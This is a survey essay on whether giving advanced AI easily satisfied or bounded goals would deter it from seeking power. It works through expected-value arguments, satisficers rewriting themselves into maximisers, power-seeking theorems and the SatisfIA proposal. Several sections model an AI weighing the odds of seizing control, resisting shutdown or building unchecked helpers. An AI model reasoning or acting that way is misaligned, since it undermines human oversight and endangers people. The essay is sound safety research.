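# Easily satisfied goals for advanced AI: the proposal, its variants and its critics

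## What makes an AI's goals easy to satisfy?

An easily satisfied goal is one that an AI can achieve completely, or very nearly, with a small share of the available resources. Some researchers have proposed giving advanced AI systems such goals as a safeguard in case the systems don't share human aims. An AI that can get all it wants from a small share has little to gain from taking the rest, and something to lose by trying, since an attempt to seize control may fail.

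Suppose an AI values control of the whole world at 1, an allotment that humans are willing to grant at 0.99, and a failed attempt at control at 0. The expected value of an attempt then equals its chance of success, so the AI does better to take the allotment unless that chance exceeds 99%. If it valued the allotment at only 0.01, any chance above 1% would justify the attempt. This assumes that the AI weighs outcomes in roughly this way and expects humans to deliver what they promise.

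### Goals, utility and the usefulness of resources

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. An AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi would want computers only as a means to that. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If so, a very capable AI might have very modest goals, but being capable would not make its goals modest.

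A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Real systems can at best approximate a maximiser, but most arguments about satiable goals use it as their model.

Maximisers with quite different final goals may pursue many of the same things. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to acquire both, if necessary by breaking into computers or robbing banks. Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence: some means, such as resources and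 survival, would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

There is a simple mathematical fact behind this, and it is weaker than it first looks. Take a set of plans open to an agent, then add further plans while leaving the old ones available, at no extra cost and with their value unchanged. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out, the best expected value within the agent's reach cannot go down. It need not go up either. An agent whose goal is already complete gains nothing from the new options, and outside the idealised case acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response. Even a small cost could then decide the matter. (Where the cost really is zero, modest goals run into trouble, as Bostrom argued with an agent that wants only 32 paperclips.)

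The philosopher David Thorstad questions a different step. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that certain means would help with most goals, that agents will pursue those means, and the much stronger claim that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with satiable goals might hold back simply because the extra money would do nothing for it. An AI could have either kind of restraint without the other.

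### Bostrom's distinction

In a March 2025 interview with Adam Ford, Bostrom contrasted satiable values with insatiable ones. He had already drawn this contrast in two places in *Superintelligence* (2014), for a different purpose in each.

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of goal in a discussion of AIs that suspect they are living in a computer simulation. His example of a "resource-insatiable" goal is a utility function linear in the number of paperclips the AI causes to exist, so that twice as many are twice as good. He contrasts this with "easily resource-satiable" goals, such as causing forty-five virtual paperclips to exist. The paperclip maximiser can largely ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, because it could make so many more paperclips if its world were real. An AI whose goal is only forty-five lacks that reason to ignore it, and might cooperate with its makers if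 it thought a simulator would reward it for doing so.

Bostrom also discusses human preferences. He notes that the observable universe, if it is as uninhabited as it looks, contains more than one vacant galaxy for every human alive. He thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion, and so have a selfish reason to favour deals that guarantee everyone a share. He adds that the argument presupposes "resource-satiable" preferences, and refers in an endnote to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman. Utilitarian preferences do not fit this assumption, because a billion galaxies could hold a billion times as many happy lives as one. Ordinary selfish preferences seem to fit it even at a far smaller scale, since most people would take a billionth of the Earth's resources over a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all of them.

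Bostrom thought that people's appetite for wealth could change with technology. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but if minds ran on computers, a thousand times the money might buy a thousand times the subjective lifespan. Unlimited greed would then make more sense than it does now. Even so, he guessed that most people would prefer 2,000 extra years of life for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble offers more years on average. How easily a preference is satisfied depends partly on what resources can buy, so an AI that seems content with a little under present technology might want more as technology changes.

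Later that year, Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) used the term more cautiously, describing "some parts of" human values as highly resource-satiable. Both works use the human case mostly to show that people could do well with a small part of a future that others control. In the safety proposal the roles are reversed, and the question is whether an AI could be content with a small part of a world that humans control.

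### Three ways of valuing resources

Let R be the amount of resources an agent has, in any convenient unit. A linear agent has utility R. A bounded agent might have utility R/(R+1), which rises with every added unit but never reaches 1. A capped agent has utility equal to the smaller of R and 1, so it gains from resources up to one unit but not from any beyond that.

In Bostrom's test, the agent stakes everything it has, R, on a 50% chance of doubling it. If it loses, it has nothing, which has a utility of 0 for all three agents. The gamble's expected utility is therefore half the utility of 2R.

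| Agent | Utility | Keep R = 1 | Gamble R = 1 | Keep R = 0.1 | Gamble R = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bounded | R/(R+1) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Capped | smaller of R and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Starting from one unit, the linear agent is indifferent to the original gamble. If the chance of winning rises to 51%, it accepts, and it will accept again after each win. Ten such bets in a row would leave it with 1,024 units about once in 840 attempts and with nothing otherwise, and it would judge this a good plan. The bounded agent refuses the original gamble and would accept only if the chance of winning were above 75%. The capped agent has no reason to accept at any odds, since it already has everything it can use.

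If the capped agent starts with a tenth of a unit, keeping it is worth 0.1 and gambling is worth half of 0.2, which is also 0.1. The agent is therefore indifferent, like the linear agent. A satiable agent far below its cap behaves like an insatiable one, at least towards gambles whose prizes stay under the cap. The bounded agent still narrowly refuses at this level, but it would accept the gamble if the chance of winning were 55%.

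Larger prizes restore some of the difference between the linear and capped agents. If each can stake a tenth of a unit for a chance of winning 1,000 units, the linear agent accepts any chance above one in 10,000. The capped agent counts the prize as only 1, so it accepts only a chance above one in ten. Most people would still not want a powerful AI to take that gamble. If the agent has nothing to begin with, the shape of its utility function gives no protection, because any chance of success is better than none. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, starts from roughly this position, in which a misaligned AI has little to lose by rebelling if humans will shut it down or modify it as soon as it openly pursues its own goal. A modest goal restrains an AI only to the extent that the AI already has, or confidently expects, most of what the goal requires.

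An agent can turn down Bostrom's gamble without being satiable. An agent whose utility is the square root of R, for example, values keeping one unit at 1 and the gamble at about 0.71, so it refuses. Yet its utility has no ceiling, and it would stake its one unit on a 1% chance of more than 10,000 units. Economists would call this agent risk-averse, meaning here that each further unit adds less utility than the one before. Satiable goals involve a stronger form of risk aversion, in which gaining the whole of the remaining universe would add little utility.

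### Properties that are easy to confuse

Utility is bounded when it can never exceed some maximum. If utility depends only on resources and rises towards a maximum, the curve must eventually flatten, after which further resources add little. Such a goal is satiable in a loose sense. An agent is strictly satiable only if its utility is capped, meaning that beyond some amount of resources, more adds nothing.

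An agent can also run out of uses for resources while remaining far from satisfied. Bostrom's paper on value porosity describes an AI that wants every region of space the size of the observable universe to contain at least one "cookie", an object that takes almost no resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. Its utility might be the fraction of regions that contain one, which cannot exceed 1. Once the AI has made a cookie in its own region, its local resources can't help fill the others, so its utility may still be close to zero. Bostrom chose this example because such an AI would be keen to trade with distant AIs that could each easily make a cookie.

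Whether a goal is *easily* satiable depends on how much it takes compared with what humanity could spare. Forethought's recommended utility function is 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α at 0.01, about $460 brings the agent to 99% of the maximum. With α at 0.000001, it takes about $4.6 million. Both versions are bounded and satiable, but the second takes ten thousand times as much money. An AI that one galaxy would satisfy also has a satiable goal, but not an easily satiable one. Nobody can hand over a galaxy today, and everything on Earth would leave the AI so far below its cap that it would treat ordinary gambles much as an agent with linear utility does. Humanity might still be able to make a credible promise of a galaxy in the distant future, given how many there are.

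A goal can be limited in place or time and still be impossible to satisfy fully. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on Earth, or as many as possible before midnight on Friday, always has a reason to make more within those limits. The Friday deadline might keep it from settling other star systems, but would still give it a strong reason to take over the world's factories this week. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists goals of limited scope, which Bostrom calls domesticity, separately from the effect of making an AI care much less about the future than the present.

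Finally, satisficing is a way of choosing actions. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected result reaches a set threshold, and its utility function can be linear. By contrast, the capped agent described above is still a maximiser, so it will take a better chance of reaching its cap whenever it finds one.

### Wanting more than others have

No fixed amount of resources can guarantee that some desires are satisfied, because they concern what other people have. John Maynard Keynes described such desires in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay predicting that economic growth would largely solve material want within a century. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative ones, which people feel only if satisfying them lifts them above others. He thought absolute needs could soon be met, but relative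 needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general level. Bostrom discusses Keynes's essay in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He had made a similar exception earlier, in *Superintelligence*, where he noted that if several people each want to top the *Forbes* rich list, no quantity of resources will satisfy them all.

If two agents each want to have more than the other, it is logically impossible for both to succeed, and doubling what they both own doesn't change that. But agents who each want no less than anyone else could all be satisfied with equal shares.

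A single AI with a relative desire, such as to be richer than humanity, could be satisfied, perhaps with very little, as long as everyone else had less. Such a desire is a poor candidate for a safe goal even when the amount involved is small, because the AI could satisfy it either by growing rich or by making humanity poor.

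## Would an AI with a modest goal still want more resources?

A capped goal removes one reason for an agent to gather resources, which is to get more of what it wants. The agent may still want resources to make sure it has succeeded, or to protect what it has. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that such reasons could lead even an AI with a tiny goal to expand without limit.

### Thirty-two paperclips

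Bostrom's example is an AI whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Because it is a maximiser, it prefers whatever plan makes success most probable. Once it has made the paperclips, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that they all meet the specification, so it can use spare resources to inspect them and replace any faulty ones. Inspections can also go wrong, so each further one raises the probability of success, by an amount that shrinks steeply but never reaches zero. Unless some other action has a higher expected utility, the AI will keep inspecting the paperclips and acquiring resources to do so.

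Bostrom made this claim on the condition that acquisition has "no relevant cost to the agent", and the claim depends heavily on that condition. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if the paperclips are right and 0 if they are not, and that it starts with a 1% doubt that they are right. Each batch of extra resources halves the remaining doubt by helping the AI find and correct mistakes. The first batch then raises expected utility by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, and so on.

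| What each batch costs the AI | Batches before it stops | Doubt remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It never stops | Falls towards zero |
| 0.00001 of full utility | 9 | 1 in 51,200 |
| A 0.0001 risk of losing everything | 6 | 1 in 6,400 |
| A one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything | 23 | About 1 in 840 million |

In the second row, a tenth batch would reduce the AI's doubt by slightly less than it would increase the risk. In the third row, a seventh batch would reduce doubt by about 0.00008 and increase risk by 0.0001.

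The risk in the last two rows might come from people who object to losing their resources. Opposition and cost restrain such an agent, but both are likely to shrink as it becomes more powerful. Between the third row and the fourth, the risk falls 100,000-fold while the number of batches rises only from 6 to 23. But if each batch had to be twice as large as the one before, the 23rd would be about four million times as large as the first.

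The same reasoning applies to seizing control. If a successful takeover would remove all the AI's doubt and a failed one would leave it with nothing, an AI with a 1% doubt would need a chance of success above 99%, the same threshold as in the earlier example of an allotment worth 0.99. With a doubt of 1 in 6,400, it would need a chance above 99.98%, which few agents have but a superintelligence might.

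### Writing a limit into the goal

Designers could try to add a penalty for effort. The forum post *Laziness in AI* suggests making an AI prefer plans that use less energy or take less computation to work out. The penalty would have to cover everything done on the AI's behalf, because an AI penalized only for its own effort could build a harder-working system to do the job. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this objection in *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

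They also doubt that training could produce a lasting aversion to excess. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, they imagine a multinational project that penalises an AI in training whenever it does too much to solve a problem. They predict that this would produce only a "surface patch", which would not survive as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. In their view, a mind that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, but not too hard, and builds nothing that would push harder.

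This is a judgment about what training can achieve, which they draw from past research but do not prove. It is a weaker objection to an AI whose utility function really does include the full cost. Bostrom himself argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to preserve their final goals. An AI that counted all resources used on its behalf as a cost would not want to create a successor that ignored that cost.

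Designers could also have the AI treat very small probabilities as zero. If it ignored any doubt below one in a million, the AI in the example would stop after 14 batches. But it might then also ignore a similarly small chance that its actions would kill someone, and enough such chances could add up to a serious risk. Also, once its doubt fell below the threshold, the AI would merely be indifferent to further resources, so almost any other reason to take them would be enough. It would need at least a slight penalty for taking them as well.

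### Guarding a small region

Bostrom's other example is a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reasons to harvest resources from outside that region. With them, it could build computers to calculate better ways of using what is inside, and stronger defences around the region.

Better plans are most useful to an AI that can always improve its region, for instance by fitting in more paperclips. They are less useful to an AI with a capped goal, which can use them only to reduce any remaining doubt about whether the goal is met. Defences could be useful to both, since someone might later undo their finished work.

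Bostrom argues that even gains this small might justify space travel, because mature technology would let an AI expand using very few resources. The AI could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from materials it finds on the way. By building just one successful probe, it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, assuming nobody else lives there.

Bostrom was describing a singleton, meaning an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. For an agent without the technology to expand easily, expansion may not be worth the resources it takes. If an agent starts late, competitors may already have taken everything within reach. An AI that runs in data centres owned and guarded by humans is in a very different position from a singleton's.

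A deadline would weaken both of his arguments. If the AI cares only whether 32 paperclips exist at noon tomorrow, nothing it does after noon can affect its utility, so further checks and defences would be worthless. The AI might still put some effort into both before noon, but it would have no time to colonise anything.

Making an agent care less about the future in general is a weaker safeguard. Bostrom finds that discounting future resources at an exponential rate would not stop an agent's expansion. The discount reduces the present value of the resources a later probe would bring in, but it reduces the present value of the resources needed to launch that probe by the same factor. He accepts that a high enough discount rate could discourage the agent from developing the technology at all, which might prevent the expansion from starting.

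### One insatiable desire among many

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have a large and messy collection of preferences rather than a single, tidy goal. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* they answer "Probably not." A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight for more, but stops caring about it once there is enough. The same person may also want to improve the world and never run out of ways to do so, which would make their preferences as a whole insatiable. If even one of an AI's many preferences is insatiable, the AI will prefer to spend all the remaining resources of the universe on that one.

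They add that an AI would also want more resources if it had even one goal it could never be certain of having achieved, or even one possession it wanted to defend until the end of time, perhaps against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy confirming the colour and preventing others from repainting it. Both arguments are close to Bostrom's, and the same costs and deadlines would limit them.

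The force of the argument from mixed desires depends on how much the insatiable desire can contribute. Suppose 99% of an AI's possible utility comes from desires that it has already satisfied, and the last 1% rises with its share of the universe. Its preferences as a whole are insatiable, but a takeover could add at most 1% of its possible utility. If failure would leave it with nothing, an attempt is again worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%.

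Without the ceiling, the AI would still get 0.99 from its satisfied desires but would also gain 0.01 for every galaxy it controls. A billion galaxies would be worth ten million, so a one-in-ten-million chance of winning them would justify risking everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right about an AI with any unbounded desire. If all its desires are bounded, their conclusion holds only when taking over is very safe or the AI has little to lose.

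The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* In his account, an AI's incentives depend on how satisfied it is with its best option that doesn't involve going rogue, how averse it is to the methods a takeover would require, how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failure, and how much it wants the power at stake. An open-ended desire gives it some ambition for power. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as having essentially no downside for the AI, so that any such ambition is enough to motivate it. If humans can restrict the AI's options, its other motives may outweigh that ambition.

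He also questions whether AIs will have so many different desires. An AI might care only about some strange version of the reward it received in training. That would weaken the argument from variety, although a single desire can also be insatiable.

### Harm from an AI that has enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI whose desires can be fully satisfied might still be disastrous for humans. If satisfying it takes a whole galaxy, the AI may view humans as competitors for it. Even if humans don't want to compete, the AI could regard them as a threat because they might build a rival superintelligence that does. The AI might also destroy humans incidentally, since it would start on Earth, and the most straightforward way to reach a few other solar systems might be to extract Earth's resources until nobody could live here. They compare this to how people destroy chimpanzees' habitats for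 land and wood, usually without any malice towards the chimpanzees.

An *easily* satiable goal removes much of this danger. An AI content with the output of one power plant doesn't need other solar systems, and humans could let it have the plant without much hardship. The argument about threats is weakened less, because humans could still switch off the AI or retake the plant, and the AI has some reason to prevent that however small its goal is. Whether it would attack them depends on how likely it thinks they are to interfere and how risky an attack would be.

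### Motives that need not survive extreme optimisation

Many of these arguments take a goal and ask what would happen if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as possible. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that almost any long-term goal that wasn't exactly right would then produce a world of little value to humans. But he denies that developers need to build AIs whose goals could pass this test, and would rather they built AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to take power. Such an AI's motives need to produce safe behaviour only in the situations it actually meets and at the level of capability it has. He compares this to image recognition, where a system can identify cats reliably enough for practical use even though specially constructed pictures will fool it.

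The motives he has in mind apply to actions more than to outcomes. An AI that refuses to lie checks whether each action involves lying. It would tell the truth now even if that led it to lie five times later, because it isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies. Similarly, an AI making 32 paperclips might reject any plan that involved stealing, however unsure it remained about the count.

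An absolute constraint can bring back something like the paperclip problem. Carlsmith warns that an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with minimising the probability that any of its actions counts as a lie. He therefore prefers to give such constraints a large but finite weight. The AI will break them when enough power is at stake if the weight is too small, and may be too cautious to be useful if it is too large. The AI might also find a way to take power that its constraints don't cover.

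Carlsmith's reply is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities humans can still restrict. On time limits, he observes that companies will want AIs that pursue results over several years, but he sees no clear commercial reason to want AIs that care about the entire future of the universe. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power.

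### What the theorems cover

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines whether power-seeking follows mathematically from having goals. He considers agents that maximise randomly generated utility functions over a finite set of outcomes. Some of these functions represent very modest goals, because all the utilities are bounded and many outcomes can be equally good or nearly so. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the outcomes.

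He first proves that if one choice leaves an agent with everything the other offers and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. This holds only on average, because an agent whose goal is already complete would gain nothing from having more.

A second theorem covers cases in which power expands the agent's options in every direction. Almost every agent will then strictly prefer more power and accept some small risk to get it. The proof works by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, as the paperclip maker does when it rechecks its count. The theorem therefore applies to satiable goals, but its condition fails if the agent can already guarantee an outcome it regards as best.

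Many real choices give an agent some kinds of power and take away others. Tarsney shows that without knowing more about agents' goals, nobody can rank all such choices by power in a way that reliably predicts which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one kind of power lets an agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second kind lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An easy-to-please agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first kind, because its expected utility is 1 with the first and about 0.92 with the second. A hard-to-please agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 0.25 instead of 0.11. Easily satisfied agents may therefore want power mainly to protect themselves against the worst cases, which fits the earlier worry about threats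 and defences.

In Tarsney's framework, most agents would be tempted to seek nearly absolute power unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it required very large sacrifices. An AI with an easily satisfied goal and cooperative humans around it might well meet the first exception. Tarsney doesn't calculate how often agents would accept a large sacrifice for a limited chance of power, though he suggests this would be the most interesting thing to know.

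*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which divides the universe into regions and has an agent maximise the sum of their utilities. If the agent doesn't care about the region where humans live, it will strip that region of resources whenever this yields a net benefit elsewhere. If it cares about the region up to some limit, it will still do so when the benefit exceeds that limit. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising. Designers could, for example, give the human region a large weight, or use bounded utilities or risk aversion to make such trades less attractive. He argues that the theorem gives no reason to think these remedies would fail, though this doesn't show that they would work.

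In the model, if an agent has all it wants elsewhere and doesn't care about humans, leaving them alone is only one of its equally good options. An agent with a modest goal would prefer restraint only if interfering had some further disadvantage for it, or if it cared at least slightly about the people affected.

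## Can an AI be designed to stop at good enough?

Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its work because it is a maximiser. Designers could try to prevent this by changing the decision rule so that the AI accepts any plan that is good enough. Or they could keep the rule and narrow the goal to affecting only a small part of the world.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for accepting what is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out that a satisficer behaves differently once it has reached its target, so satisficing is more than a way to approximate maximising with less effort. Foraging animals show a similar pattern. Those getting less food than they need tend to prefer sources that vary a lot, while those getting enough tend to prefer reliable ones.

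Stopping at good enough would be a useful trait in a powerful AI, but the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that it would last. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post, he imagines an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It would meet this target once it was 90% sure of having made ten. But if it can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to reach the target.

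Armstrong argues that an agent that maximises any given utility function achieves at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical agent that satisfices it. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So if a satisficer could reach its target by some complicated strategy, it could also reach it by becoming a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to find the strategy. This may be less work for an AI that can easily modify itself.

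The inequality on its own shows only that the change would be acceptable to the satisficer. If staying as it is would also reach the target, its rule favours neither course. Armstrong also makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers, as humans who inspect an AI's code might well do.

A commenter called BruceyB answered the first of these doubts with a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that, as a satisficer, she would take the 9.

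| Sally's rule | Loses the toss | Wins the toss | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting no more than 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Maximiser | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |

Before the toss, Sally expects to fall half a paperclip short of her target if she remains a satisficer and to just reach it if she becomes a maximiser, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

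Her trouble comes from judging one move at a time. If she could choose a whole plan before the toss and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers able to plan this way would often already behave like maximisers. Another commenter noted that a satisficer still differs from a maximiser because it can choose on other grounds when several plans reach the target. With a target of 8.5, for example, Sally could stay as she was.

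### Two meanings of "enough"

The last column of the table suggests a deeper objection to Armstrong's argument. If Sally has no use for a tenth paperclip, she gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. Whether the argument works depends on whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the number she actually gets.

Armstrong's satisficer accepts any option whose expected number of paperclips is at least 9. One commenter observed that it would therefore accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. An agent that maximises the expected value of "paperclips, capped at 9" would make nine paperclips instead, because it counts the prize of 10^101 as only 9.

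As Armstrong replied, the second agent is a maximiser with bounded utility, so it still has the paperclip maker's problem of residual doubt, even though it sounds much closer to what people mean by being satisfied. He regarded the rest of the dispute as one about words, since satisficers in his sense tend to become maximisers and those in the other sense already are. The choice still matters for safety, because the first rule permits reckless gambles that the second forbids, but doesn't require the endless checking that the second can call for.

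Requiring the first agent to *keep* its expected utility above the target doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong pointed out that the AI could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, since its expected utility would never fall without new information.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

A satisficer could cause trouble without changing itself. Several commenters on Armstrong's post worried that it might build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper could carry on after the satisficer had reached its target. Even a simple paperclip factory that copied itself could be very dangerous without being a maximiser. The satisficer's rule doesn't forbid such plans, and they may be among the easiest ways to reach the target. Armstrong agreed that it would be very tricky to program in a ban on becoming or releasing anything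 like a maximiser.

Satisficing leaves open which acceptable plan the AI will choose. The AI researcher Alexander Turner argued in 2021 that satisficers choosing at random would also tend to seek power, and he and Prasad Tadepalli gave a formal version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In their example, three outcomes, A, B and C, are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in any of the six possible orders. Suppose that humans switch the AI off in A, while B and C require it to keep running. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

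In two of the six orders, A is worth 0, so the satisficer always chooses B or C. In the other four, A and one other outcome are acceptable, so it chooses A, and is switched off, half the time. Across all six orders, it keeps running with an average probability of two-thirds. A maximiser has the same probability, since the best outcome is B or C in four of the six orders. Lowering the satisficer's standards so that it accepts all three outcomes doesn't change the average, because two of the three keep it running.

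The easier a goal is to satisfy, the more plans will achieve it, and many of those plans may involve taking power unnecessarily. If 1,000 plans were acceptable and only ten left humans in control, an AI choosing among them at random would leave humans in control 1% of the time.

The result assumes that the set of outcomes available with more power contains several copies of the set available with less. It also gives equal weight to every reshuffling of the utilities, whereas developers choose goals for a purpose. Thorstad argues that an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues does not establish power-seeking on a catastrophic scale. Still, Turner's argument covers every decision rule that depends only on the plans' expected utility, including rules that rank a middling value above a high one. An AI needs some further reason to prefer the harmless plans, such as a habit of choosing the acceptable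 plan that changes the least.

### Aiming for a target

In 2017, Armstrong described an exception to his own argument, a "doubly bounded" satisficer designed to keep its expected utility from being too low or too high. A commenter on the 2011 post had suggested something similar, an agent that assigns a value of 1 to any expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11, and 0 to anything else. A maximiser would usually overshoot 11, so this agent has a reason not to become one, unless overshooting is impossible. On Sally's game show, for example, even a maximiser's expected total is only 9 paperclips.

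SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig and others began posting about in 2023, develops this idea into what they call aspiration-based agents. In its basic version, the AI tries to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a given value, whereas an ordinary satisficer aims for at least that value and could meet its goal by maximising. The AI first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, it can hit any target between them.

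An AI could meet a target for its expected total by choosing at random between the plan with the highest expected total and the plan with the lowest, with the odds set so that the average equals the target. This is the easiest method but a terrible one, because an AI asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might gamble between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm avoids this by mixing less extreme actions. At each step it picks one action with an expected total at or below the target and another with an expected total at or above it, chooses between them at random with odds that make the average match the target, and then sets a new target for whatever situation follows.

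In another SatisfIA example, an AI shops for apples. It can walk to a market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with a probability of two-thirds. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If its target is an average of four, it could walk and buy six apples a third of the time and three otherwise. It could also take public transport and buy six whenever it arrives in time, coming home with nothing the other third of the time. Both plans average exactly four apples, even though the AI never brings home four on any single trip.

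Since many plans will usually hit the target, designers can have the AI choose among them using other criteria. The project suggests reducing the variability of the result and limiting both how much the AI changes its environment and its capacity to alter the world drastically. These criteria address Turner's point better than the target does, because they give the AI a basis for choosing other than expected utility. How much safety they add depends on how well designers can define them.

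*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to ranges of acceptable values and to several measures at once. An ordinary satisficer is a special case where the range runs from the minimum acceptable value to the highest the AI could achieve. After its first few steps, such an AI may aim for a narrower range that excludes the highest value. A satisficer can therefore come to avoid maximising more often than it did before, whereas in Armstrong's argument satisficers turn into maximisers.

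So far this is a theory of how planning agents could work. SatisfIA's basic proof covers a finite world model that predicts correctly, and the project assumes that developers will write the decision algorithm by hand rather than let it emerge from training. The project explicitly rules out designs in which a single large neural network makes the decisions, so its approach can't simply be added to a present-day language model. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead describes a robot that pursues an objective, a measure of humans' long-term power, but maximises it only softly.

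### Limiting what the goal covers

Bostrom discusses domesticity in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, as one of several ways to choose an AI's motives. Specifying how a superintelligence should behave in general would mean settling every trade-off it might face. Bostrom thought it might be easier to specify how it should behave in one narrow setting, where it acts on a small scale and in only a few ways. The specification could then leave out much of what humans value, because the AI would have no motive to interfere with those things.

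His main example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Wanting the answers to be as accurate as possible is not a domestic goal, even though answering questions is a narrow activity, because the AI could improve its accuracy by taking over more computers. Designers would have to limit the resources it wants to use and make it want to affect the world as little as possible, apart from the ordinary effects of giving truthful answers. Domesticity also complements physical containment, because an AI that doesn't want to get out is less likely to look for weaknesses in its containment.

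A small effect is hard to define. Everything an AI does changes the world slightly, if only by heating the air around a computer, and some of those changes will have large consequences years later. The AI therefore needs a measure of which changes count, and Bostrom stresses that this measure has to agree with our own. Counting physical changes wouldn't work, because deleting a patient's allergy record disturbs far fewer atoms than watering a lawn but may do far more harm.

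An AI also needs a baseline to measure its effects against. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI done nothing, curing a disease counts as a huge effect, and the AI might try to cancel the benefits by letting the patients die of something else. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI may try to stop people from making changes. Designers could make exceptions for the effects they want, but a long enough list would bring back much of the work of specifying human values.

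SatisfIA's proposed criteria are meant to be largely independent of human values, which would make them easier to write down. The allergy record suggests the criteria would miss some of the changes people care about most, though they might catch very large ones, such as covering a country in solar panels.

An AI designed for domesticity is also still a maximiser. If its goal is to keep its outside effects as small as possible, it may keep looking for ways to reduce them further, much as the paperclip maker keeps recounting its paperclips. The penalty has to cover those efforts too.

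### Experiments with bounded targets

Experiments can partly answer whether current AIs can keep to a limited goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four simple simulations. Each model attempted each simulation ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step it saw a few numbers describing the situation, chose how much to harvest or consume, and received a reward score in text.

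| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows, without large swings | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both largely succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Both sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Divide up to ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Both often neglected one goal |

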